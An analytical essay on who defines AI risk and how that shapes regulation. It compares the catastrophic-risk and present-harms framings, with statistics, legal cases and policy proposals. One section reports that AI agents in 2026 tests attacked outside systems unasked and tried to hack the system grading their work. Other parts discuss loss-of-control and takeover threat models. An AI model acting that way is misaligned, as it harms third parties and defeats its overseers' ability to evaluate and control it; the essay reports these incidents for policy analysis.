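# Who Defines AI Risk, and What the Definition Does to Regulation

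## What a risk definition is and what it decides

A law that limits a dangerous activity depends on a definition of risk that specifies which harms count, how they are measured, what level triggers the law, and who has to prove them. For most familiar dangers these choices were settled long ago and few people notice them, but for artificial intelligence (AI) they are still open. Some researchers, companies and officials want AI rules to deal first with rare events that could kill large numbers of people or leave humans unable to control AI systems. Others want to start with harm that is already happening, such as discrimination, surveillance and fraud. Although this dispute continues, the European Union and several American states have put definitions of AI risk into statute since 2024, and the wording determines which companies have any duties under these laws.

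A hazard is a thing or activity that can cause harm, and harm is injury or loss. In *Risk*, a 1989 guide for a committee of the US National Research Council, Fischhoff points out that hazards often bring benefits too, so a ban is seldom the obvious answer. Risk is how likely a hazard is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be, on some chosen measure. Engineers often multiply the two, so a one-in-a-hundred yearly chance of an accident that kills 500 people comes to five expected deaths a year. A threshold is a number above which a rule applies, such as a dose, a death toll or, for AI, the amount of computing power used to train a model.

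### Slovic's claim

Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the measure. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge danger, argued in *The Risk Game* (1997) that whoever controls the definition of risk controls the "rational solution" to the problem, and he called defining risk "an exercise in power". His point concerns the figure that an analyst gives a decision-maker, not whether danger is real. To produce that figure, somebody has to decide which outcomes to include, whose exposure to estimate, and which model to use to relate dose to illness. Officials then rank their options by the result, so different decisions at the start can change which option ranks first, even when every calculation is correct.

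Even when analysts measure risk only in deaths, they must choose how to express it. Slovic (2010), in *The Psychology of Risk*, lists nine ways to express the risk of dying from a hazard, including deaths per million people, deaths per facility, deaths per ton of chemical produced and loss of life expectancy. Using loss of life expectancy gives a child's death more weight than a pensioner's, while a simple count weights them equally, and either choice is a value judgment.

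Experts and the public often make these choices differently. In a 1977 ranking of 30 activities and technologies that Slovic reproduces, laypeople put nuclear power first and experts put it 20th, while laypeople put X-rays 22nd and experts put them seventh. A good part of the disagreement was over what the word "risk" covers. When researchers asked for estimates of annual deaths, laypeople gave roughly the same answers as the experts. When asked about "risk", laypeople gave weight to other things, such as the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations, while the experts' answers stayed close to annual deaths.

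In 1984 decision analysts compared the risks of six competing energy technologies and found that the ranking depended on how they defined risk. Suppose one power source kills ten workers every year, and a rival has the one-in-a-hundred accident described above and otherwise harms nobody. The rival is twice as safe if risk means average deaths per year, but fifty times as dangerous if it means deaths in the worst year. Fischhoff adds that much of the bitterness in the energy disputes of the period concerned whether a technology's risk should include the risk of any back-up power source it needs.

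Slovic says only that a new definition will "likely" change the ranking of options. If one option does less harm than another on every proposed measure, no redefinition will reverse their order. Control of the definition matters when the measures rank the options differently. Slovic also reports and rejects a rival diagnosis from Stephen Breyer, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who blamed public misperception for costly rules against negligible risks and proposed a small central group of civil servants to make risk regulation consistent. Slovic granted that technical analysis is vital but doubted that more of it could settle a conflict over values.

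### Coal mining, counted two ways

Slovic's best example comes from the risk analysts Edmund Crouch and Richard Wilson. Between 1950 and 1970, American coal mining became much safer per ton of coal and somewhat more dangerous per worker. Official figures support this. The table takes deaths and numbers of miners from the US Mine Safety and Health Administration's *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025*, and output from the US Energy Information Administration's *Coal Production, Selected Years, 1949-2011* (560.4 million short tons in 1950 and 612.7 million in 1970).

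| Measure | 1950 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 643 | 260 | down 60% |
| Deaths per million short tons | 1.15 | 0.42 | down 63% |
| Deaths per thousand miners | 1.33 | 1.80 | up 35% |

Fischhoff notes that productivity explains the gap. Deaths per miner equal deaths per ton multiplied by tons per miner. Output per miner rose from about 1,160 tons a year to about 4,240, a factor of 3.66, while deaths per ton fell to 0.37 of their old level, so each miner's risk of death rose to 1.35 times what it was. Fewer people died in total because the industry dug slightly more coal with less than a third of the workforce, but each remaining miner was more likely to die.

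The right measure depends on the question. A government that needs a certain amount of coal can reasonably ask how many people die per ton mined, and a union leader how likely a member is to be killed this year.

The rise in deaths per worker is less certain than the fall in deaths per ton, because a single explosion can change a year's total. Averaging the five years around each date (1948 to 1952 and 1968 to 1972) shows almost no change, from 1.54 deaths per thousand miners to 1.55. Comparing the first and last five years within the period shows a rise from 1.44 to 1.76. The choice of years is therefore also part of the definition. It is safe to conclude that deaths per ton fell sharply and that deaths per worker did not fall.

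Miners' advocates had seen the problem decades earlier. In *Reuben Williams and His Brothers*, an article in *Labor Age*, Silverman (1927) accused statisticians of using tonnage to cover up the slaughter in American mines. She quoted the statistician Royal Meeker, who thought that hours worked were the only fair basis. She reported that a bituminous miner in the United States produced three times as much per day as one in England or Germany. An American mine could therefore have three times as many deaths per day worked as an English one, but the same number per ton.

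### Where a definition enters the law

A statute defines risk through several choices, and the choice of measure is only one of them. The definition enters law through the rule's scope, the harms it lists, its unit, its threshold, the burden of proof and who assesses the risk.

The scope of a risk definition determines what counts as the hazard. The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of a 1996 report on risk decisions, describes how a regulator of chlorine chemistry can assess dioxins, a narrow class of compounds, or treat the thousands of organochlorines as one hazard. The chemical industry has a large stake in the choice. Grouping can turn many small problems into a large one. In Fischhoff's example, lead in the environment sounds like a matter for national policy, while lead solder in tuna cans may not. For AI, the EU's category of systemic risk covers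 only large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks.

The choice of which harms to count can make a disaster look smaller or larger. In 1987 two men looking for scrap metal in Brazil broke open a capsule of radioactive caesium. Four people died and fifty needed treatment for contamination. If the list of harms includes only those to human health, this was a local accident. But the National Academies also record 20 million dollars in clean-up costs and a 50 percent fall in the wholesale value of the state's farm products.

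The unit of risk can be something other than a count of deaths, such as the risk one facility adds or the total risk from all the pollution in a city. When a company proposed a soil decontamination plant in Chester, Pennsylvania, a poor and mostly Black city that already had two oil refineries and a trash incinerator, the state's environmental agency planned to estimate only the extra risk from the new plant. Residents objected that the plant would add to a pollution burden that was already unfair. The federal Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to assess the cumulative risk from all the pollution in the city, which could be large even if the new plant added little.

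A threshold then determines which of the measured harms trigger a duty. California's definition of catastrophic risk from AI, for instance, sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage. Any harm below the threshold falls outside the rule, however often it recurs.

The burden of proof is the duty to show that a product is safe, or that it is dangerous, before the law acts. It matters most when there is little evidence. If a chemical gives tumours to one animal in a hundred and a laboratory tests it on fifty animals, there is about a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) that none will develop a tumour. A tumour-free result leaves the chemical on sale if the regulator has to prove danger, but it is weak support if the maker has to prove safety, since it is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. Fischhoff notes more generally that testing many chemicals on small samples misses more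 carcinogens and raises fewer false alarms, and that this bias grows when regulators adopt scientists' caution about declaring an effect.

The choice of assessor matters because assessors bring their own assumptions. California's agriculture department treated the Mediterranean fruit fly as a recent arrival that spraying could wipe out. Critics replied that the fly had already settled in the state, so spraying could not eradicate it and biological control deserved study. According to the National Academies, they also argued that the state had an interest in assuming the fly was new, because a spraying campaign could cheaply persuade buyers that Californian fruit was free of flies. Much of the official analysis addressed the real question of whether the spray harmed residents, but it took for granted that spraying could eradicate the fly.

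Such choices do not stay put. Fischhoff observes that some hazard categories widen as officials apply a precedent to new cases, and that others narrow as interested parties win exceptions. Once a definition stands in law or official practice and the parties work under it, willingly or not, it is a definitional settlement. Four questions make one settlement comparable with another:

- Who defined the hazard?
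- In what unit did they measure it?
- Who had to prove what?
- Who could revise the definition afterwards?

### How to tell whether a definition worked

A settlement can satisfy everyone who signed it without protecting anyone, so the answers need testing against results. Oversight is effective if it measurably reduced harm or kept dangerous products off the market. It is lasting if it survived changes of government, lawsuits and organised attempts to weaken it. Oversight can meet one of these tests and fail the other. A rule may save lives for three years before a court strikes it down, or last for decades because it is too weak for anyone to bother attacking.

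The word "measurably" raises the problem of units again, but the later coal record shows that the choice of denominator matters much less when an improvement is large. In 2025, according to MSHA, eight coal miners died out of 62,246, or 0.13 per thousand, about a fourteenth of the 1970 rate. The agency began to include office workers in 1973, which lowers the rate without making any mine safer, but that change could hardly account for a fourteenfold fall.

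The cause of an improvement is harder to establish. According to the U.S. Energy Information Administration, surface mines produced a quarter of American coal in 1950 and 44 per cent in 1970, and these mines have no roof that could collapse on miners. That shift, new machinery and other changes contributed to safety alongside any law of the period. Public opinion, lawsuits and cheaper substitutes likewise contributed alongside the laws on leaded petrol, medicines and banking.

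Another weakness is that historians and policy writers choose their cases rather than drawing them at random from all regulated hazards. Cases become famous because they ended in scandal or triumph, while a hazard that a competent office handled quietly for fifty years leaves little literature. Comparing a dozen famous cases can show that an arrangement is possible, or that a supposed law of politics has exceptions, but it can't show how likely the arrangement is to work for AI.

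### Three camps on AI risk

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) examines three groups now competing to define AI risk. It takes one manifesto-like text from each group and compares the views in these texts on the future, the present social order, the role of science and the room left for human choice.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), represents the camp that fears catastrophe. MIRI is a research organisation that expects AI smarter than humans to wipe out humanity unless governments stop or strictly control its development. It defines the harm as extinction or the loss of human control, and its remedy is an international "off switch". The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the camp that puts present harms first. In it, the harms fall on marginalised communities, who should help to shape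 the technology and may refuse it. The third text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen, in which the danger is stagnation and regulators are among its causes.

The three disagree as much about who should define AI risk as about what to fear. Oldenburg and Papyshev read MIRI as favouring experts and central coordination, while Andreessen trusts markets and entrepreneurs, and DAIR trusts affected communities. They also fault each text for presenting AI's course as fixed unless the world adopts the writer's own remedy. That criticism seems fair to MIRI and Andreessen, but it is less convincing for DAIR, which openly rejects inevitability. The criticism of DAIR is based on its belief that inequality will persist unless people fight it, and by that standard almost any call for reform would have the same fault.

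Three texts can show that the definitions conflict and on what, but not how many people hold each view, how much members of one camp differ among themselves, or how much influence each view has. Oldenburg and Papyshev see traces of the narratives in law, such as the computing-power threshold in the 2023 US executive order, but they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers and that finding out would require interviews. They cite a broader study, Bakiner's 2023 analysis of 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act, which also found groups framing the problem in conflicting ways. Oldenburg and Papyshev's three-way division leaves out people who regard AI as an ordinary technology and people who care more about who gets to choose than about which harm comes first.

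## The case for putting catastrophe first

The catastrophic-risk framing is the view that AI rules should deal with catastrophe first. It is more widely held than MIRI's call for an off switch, which is an extreme version of it. In May 2023 the heads of AI companies and many leading scientists signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Two of the signatories, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Yann LeCun of Meta, who shared the prize, publicly disagreed. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) took the range of expert opinion as a sign of great uncertainty, and thought that with stakes this high, uncertainty was reason enough to study the danger more.

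### From irreversible harm to a few developers

The declaration gave no argument, but Bengio has since supplied one based on harm that nobody can undo or compensate for. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that extinction would be so bad that even people who think it unlikely should give it special attention, if only to make sure that its probability is tiny. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) goes further and calls for an international ban on more powerful AI, arguing that all other efforts at resilience are worthless if humanity dies out.

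Harm that AI already does can be irreversible too. EconoFact describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about his mental health. But after a death like his, other people are still alive to sue and to change the product, which nobody could do after extinction.

Societies usually make technologies safer by learning from accidents. Legislators write a rule, companies find the loopholes, and legislators patch them. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to patch the rules against an AI better at finding loopholes than the best legal team. He adds that laws and treaties take years or decades to put in place, while nobody knows when such systems will arrive. In *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with Hampson, he says worried scientists hope for a "Goldilocks accident", large enough to alarm people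 but too small to do serious damage to infrastructure or institutions. He fears that the danger will instead grow so gradually that people get used to it.

The argument from irreversibility is much stronger for extinction than for lesser disasters. A cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars would still leave governments able to respond. A law that sets its threshold at some number of deaths or dollars therefore covers many events to which the argument only partly applies.

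Markets and courts may not deter developers enough to prevent a catastrophe. Bengio argues that a company pursuing profit has little reason to consider harm to everyone else, and he cites fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide as examples. Lawsuits do make companies pay for some of this harm. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its driving software and awarded the victims more than $240 million. But a company worth $100 billion that causes a trillion dollars of damage can lose only $100 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to consider only a tenth of the harm. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Trout (2024) points out that governments, which usually cover what companies can't, are also judgment-proof against existential risks.

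The last step is deciding where to intervene, and Trout argues that liability should fall on the developers of AI models because they can avoid the harm most cheaply. A safeguard built into a model applies to all its users at once, whereas policing users means finding each dangerous one. Controlling developers works best while few companies can build the most capable models, known as frontier models. If many can, it becomes more like policing users.

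### What the law would regulate

If these steps hold, the law should require models to be examined before release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified outside body for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only if it presented unacceptable risks in one of these four areas. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

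Risk here depends on what a model can do, regardless of what its customers use it for. A small model that rejected job applicants because of their race would fall below the threshold, and a large one that did the same could still pass because discrimination is not among the four dangers.

Even people who put catastrophe first disagree about which risks to include. Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) names three kinds of catastrophe: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. Amodei also fears concentrated power, but he would address it through separate measures, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. His regulator could not hold back a model because of that risk.

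Amodei is less clear about the burden of proof. He compares frontier models with aircraft and says the authorities should block models that do not meet high safety standards, which suggests that the developer has to show safety. But the powers he lists let the government act once it has determined that the risks are unacceptable, which suggests that somebody has to show danger. Bengio is clearer, since he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about.

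Until 2026 Amodei asked for much less. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear for detailed rules, so Anthropic supported laws that only required developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. He had seen the problem in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. He warns that a fixed list of requirements for future models could easily put 95 per cent of the compliance effort into items that matter very little while missing some of the biggest risks. He now considers the risks clear enough for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. His four areas could still become as outdated as any earlier list.

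Tests may also be unable to capture this kind of danger. *On Danger, Risk, and the Space Between* (Parra-Orlandoni, 2026) observes that companies and agencies warn of irreversible catastrophe and then translate those warnings into benchmarks, disclosures and audits, even though a diffuse and irreversible danger does not fit a clean metric. Before the 2008 financial crisis, each bank modelled the risk on its own balance sheet, and no regulator was responsible for monitoring how risks were correlated across banks. Testing AI models one at a time would leave a similar gap if the danger came from many systems acting together.

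By September 2026 Amodei no longer thought that better precautions would be enough without a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that summer a group of AI agents had attacked real computer systems without being asked. His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
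- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Dario Amodei has changed his mind about slowing AI development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, recalls that in January he thought it essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but he now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. He was not alone in the industry. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of frontier AI companies, had 1,134 signatures by 28 July, according to a copy of the signatory list (akrolsmir, 2026).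 Critics such as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, object to letting the industry police itself, particularly when the company winning the race suggests it.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation and added a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Unlike MIRI, which also puts catastrophe first, Amodei still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable.

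### A small probability times a very large loss

Multiplying probability by loss shows why catastrophe could deserve priority, and also where the case is weakest. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Suppose the damage is $240 billion, close to the modelled loss that *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) reports for an attack on nuclear power plants. Suppose also that a safety regime costing $1 billion a year would prevent the disaster entirely.

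| Yearly probability of the disaster | Expected loss per year | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $24 million | 2.4 cents |
| 1 in 1,000 | $240 million | 24 cents |
| 1 in 240 | $1 billion | $1 |
| 1 in 100 | $2.4 billion | $2.40 |
| 1 in 10 | $24 billion | $24 |

The regime costs more than it is expected to save at the top of the table, but much less at the bottom. If it prevented only half of such disasters, it would break even at a probability of 1 in 120 instead of 1 in 240.

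Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so even a yearly probability of one in a million amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year, not counting future generations. Almost any precaution looks worthwhile by that measure, including precautions against dangers that somebody has only imagined. The method therefore gives a legislator little help in choosing among them.

Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. There is no record of past cases to check estimates against, so the available figures are informed opinions. *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (Bengio, 2024) cites a survey of nearly 3,000 published machine-learning researchers in which between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so roughly half or more put it lower. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan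 Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the probability above 10 per cent within ten years, or a little over 1 per cent a year if the risk is spread evenly.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way. If the yearly probability had been 10 per cent since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the chance of four years without one would still have been about 66 per cent (0.9^4). The models also changed so much in that time that the four years hardly count as repeated trials of the same thing.

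Bengio argues that not knowing the probability is a reason for caution. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026) summarises a podcast on which he called even a 1 per cent chance of something going very badly wrong unacceptable. But delay can also kill patients like Amodei's father, who died of a disease a few years before a cure came. Bengio accepts this and would rather find the cure for cancer a bit later than risk everyone's death. That seems right if the risk is 1 per cent, but much less obviously right if it is one in a billion.

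Amodei says the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and he rejects the idea of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, more than argues, that good choices can make the risk very small. Even if Amodei is right, legislators still have to know how far a given rule would lower the probability of disaster, which is no easier to measure than the probability itself.

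### Pricing a disaster that has never happened

In August 2026, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors proposed treating AI disasters the way the US government treats terrorism. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who studies the regulation of medicines and finance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers had little past data for pricing the risk of another attack. Congress responded in 2002 with a programme that requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover, while the government pays most of the losses above a certain level.

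Since 2016 the programme has included a yearly "data call", in which the Treasury writes a detailed scenario and insurers estimate what it would cost them and the government. A third party combines their answers and removes the names. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The scenario specifies the coordinates of the crash and how soon the cloud service returns. Participation has been mandatory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90 per cent respond.

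Carpenter and his co-authors want an exercise for AI similar to the terrorism programme, which costs between $4 million and $7 million a year. At $7 million a year, the AI version would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly probability of a $240 billion disaster by about 1 in 34,000.

Expected loss is a scenario's cost multiplied by its probability, but the exercise would have insurers estimate only the cost. Carpenter and his co-authors expect underwriting to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but the data call they describe doesn't require anyone to state a probability.

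*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main obstacle comes before any calculation, because analysts have not thought of many possible disasters and tend to infer future risks only from past ones. Writing scenarios every year would lengthen the list of disasters they consider and might suggest countermeasures, even if the damage estimates were poor.

The most obvious objection is that an AI disaster could be global and could set off others. Carpenter and his co-authors reply that a bioweapon or a cyberattack causes kinds of damage that insurers already know how to value, whether or not AI was involved. This is convincing for those two dangers, but not for a permanent loss of human control, which is unlike anything insurers already cover.

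Catastrophe bonds, the subject of AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, could come closer to providing a probability of disaster. Investors in such a bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, so the interest they demand partly reflects how likely they think it is. They would also demand extra interest for the risk of losing money just as AI shares fall, which would make the probability harder to estimate. These bonds cannot price the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

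### Agents that left their tests

Incidents in summer 2026 provided a different kind of evidence. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic made a similar admission about models it was testing, as Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own*. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

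In these events, agents attacked outsiders unasked, a part of the catastrophic scenario that a sceptic could previously have called speculation. The rest of the scenario is still a forecast. Amodei infers that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His inference assumes that the agents' abilities will grow faster than the defences against them.

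A milder reading is also possible. Simmons (2026), in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say*, reports that Anthropic attributed its own incidents to failures of the testing environment. If so, better-sealed tests would prevent some repeat incidents. But such failures would not explain why OpenAI's agents pursued targets unrelated to their task.

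An evaluator also can't calculate a rate of attacks from a handful of incidents without knowing how many comparable runs ended without one. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could inspect records of those runs. His forecast will be easier to check. He predicted that the swarm would become capable of taking over the internet within six to twelve months of September 2026, so the period ends in September 2027. If no model comes close to that ability by then, the forecast was too pessimistic, unless the companies have slowed down as he asked.

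## The case for putting present harms first

The present-harms framing is the view that AI rules should first address the harm that AI already does. It relies less on forecasts than the case for catastrophe, because its evidence is people whom AI systems have already hurt. In March 2023 an open letter calling for a pause in AI research cited the 2021 language-model paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". The paper's four listed authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender, objected. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* blames the people and companies that deploy automated systems,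 and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

### Harms on record

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Bender and Alex Hanna of DAIR list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, wage theft by software that manages workers, and deepfake pornography of real people. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives some idea of how common AI incidents are. The AI Incident Database, whose editors check each submission, recorded 233 cases in 2024 and 362 in 2025 in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

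These counts are good enough to show that such injuries are real and keep happening, which is all the argument from documented harm requires. They can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because nobody divides them by the amount of use. The database also over-represents conspicuous cases and those covered by English-language media.

Many of these harms fall on people with little power. An employer chooses the software that screens applicants and saves money by using it, while the applicants have no say and may not know it exists. Hanna and Bender also point to the gig workers who label disturbing material so that chatbots can avoid producing it. If the people who build and buy AI also define its risks, they can easily leave out harms they don't suffer.

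Many of these harms, such as discrimination in hiring, wage theft and defamation, were illegal long before machine learning, so a legislator doesn't have to prove a new kind of danger. A duty tied to a known injury is also easier to enforce. A court can examine whether a lender turned people down because of their race, but it has no way to check whether a developer cut the probability of extinction from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

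Enforcement still depends on the victim finding out. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, the law professor Margot Kaminski notes that litigants often have trouble proving causation for AI harms. This is one reason people who put present harms first ask for transparency so often. A rejected applicant who never learns that software made the decision can't sue over it.

### The argument about priorities

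None of this shows that present harms should come before catastrophe. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for that priority in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, on the grounds that attention is limited. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, so making extinction a global priority would take effort away from addressing surveillance, disinformation and workers' problems. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could also end humanity but is so unlikely that preventing it gets little money. They don't want research on extinction to stop.

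Richards and his co-authors also compare the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it makes no difference to the calculation how likely the loss is. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who relies on a one-in-a-billion chance, but not to Bengio or Hubinger, who worry about much larger probabilities.

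Their argument for waiting is that there would be visible checkpoints on the way to extinction. AI will depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until somebody automates mines, factories and power plants. Governments would also have to give it control of weapons of mass destruction before it could use them. The argument is fairly convincing for extinction, but much less so for smaller catastrophes. The agents that attacked outside computer systems in summer 2026 needed neither robots nor weapons, and a more damaging cyberattack wouldn't either.

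AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, takes a more moderate position. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but reject a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with broad human-like abilities. They object that people who treat AGI as inevitable make policy take its arrival as given, when policy could promote or avoid it. They also object to presenting expert polls about unprecedented events as if they were frequencies, like the results of coin flips.

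Their deeper objection is that the calculation is less neutral than it looks. Nearly everyone opposes extinction, so putting it first seems impartial. But dignity and justice are hard to express as numbers, so a method that adds up expected losses tends to give them little weight. In an ethics based on rights, a benefit to one group can't simply cancel a violation of another's basic rights.

Most of this criticism is aimed at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate present decisions. Bengio's case would hold even without counting trillions of future people, since the death of everyone alive now would be bad enough. Loi and his co-authors also describe how rights violations could weaken democracy, which could lead to failures of coordination and eventually an inability to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned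 AI, but admit that the suspected bias against such complicated routes needs empirical research.

Other critics of AI companies refuse to rank the dangers. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* quotes Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, whose working group thought that present harms and uncertain future hazards both deserved urgent attention. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether concern about one displaces concern about the other.

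### "Risk" and "harm"

Some critics distrust the word "risk" itself. A claimant who loses her benefits because of a faulty algorithm has suffered a harm, while everyone whose claim it processes faces a risk. Specialists confuse the two, and *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) gives the example of a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although an inadequate fail-safe injures nobody until something else goes wrong.

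Whether a harm has already happened can determine who can sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court let people claim damages if their reports had gone to outside businesses, but not if the reports had stayed in the agency's files, because a risk of future harm alone was not enough.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that lawmakers who describe AI's harms as risks also import the habits of risk regulation. It looks ahead, so it usually pays nothing to people who have already suffered. It tends to assume that society will adopt a technology and tries to repair it, when the better course might be not to use it. And it works with totals and averages, which can hide what happens to a minority. Suppose a welfare office replaces its system for detecting fraud:

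| Claimants | Wrongly accused, old system | Wrongly accused, new system |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (90,000) | 1,350 (1.5%) | 450 (0.5%) |
| Minority (10,000) | 150 (1.5%) | 550 (5.5%) |
| All (100,000) | 1,500 (1.5%) | 1,000 (1.0%) |

The new system makes a third fewer false accusations overall, but more than three times as many against the minority, who are a tenth of the claimants and now receive over half of the false accusations. An official who looks only at the total in the bottom row would approve the system, while a judge applying discrimination law would want to see the minority's figures in the row above.

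Pownall and Kanayama argue that the word "risk" lets companies postpone responsibility. A company that talks about speculative risks can join public discussions of safety without changing its products, whereas admitting to a harm raises the question of who will pay for it. Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a convenient subject for a business, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't.

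Neither work describes a company that escaped an actual legal duty by calling a harm a risk. The point about convenience is also weaker now that Amodei has asked for a law that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model. Treating harms as risks can also make companies responsible earlier. An employer who must assess a hiring tool before using it has a duty to applicants before the tool has rejected anyone, while a law that applies only after harm occurs offers nothing until someone has been hurt. Kaminski herself thinks risk regulation may in many ways fit AI well enough, provided that lawmakers correct for its blind spots.

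### The dispute at Bletchley Park

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government conceded that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and offered a broad one that covered physical, psychological and economic harm to anyone from individuals to whole nations. It then narrowed the agenda to frontier models, plus a few specialised systems with dangerous capabilities, and to two kinds of risk: misuse, for example in biological attacks or cyberattacks, and loss of control.

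The government said it was not dismissing bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international forums and domestic policy could deal with them better. That was a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting of about 100 people, but it meant that the harms with the most evidence got the least time at the most prominent event.

More than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, protested against the UK AI summit in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes the letter's examples of harm "in the here and now", such as losing a job because of an algorithm or being profiled for a loan by postcode. The signatories objected to the guest list as much as to the agenda. According to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, most of the civil society groups in town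 met at the British Library because they were not invited to Bletchley.

The word "frontier" also drew criticism. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reports that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it a moving target that left existing models ungoverned. He was referring to an industry group's definition, which covered only models that exceeded the best available. The British definition also included models that matched the best, so part of his criticism did not apply to it. But a model would still fall outside the definition once better ones overtook it, however many people still used it.

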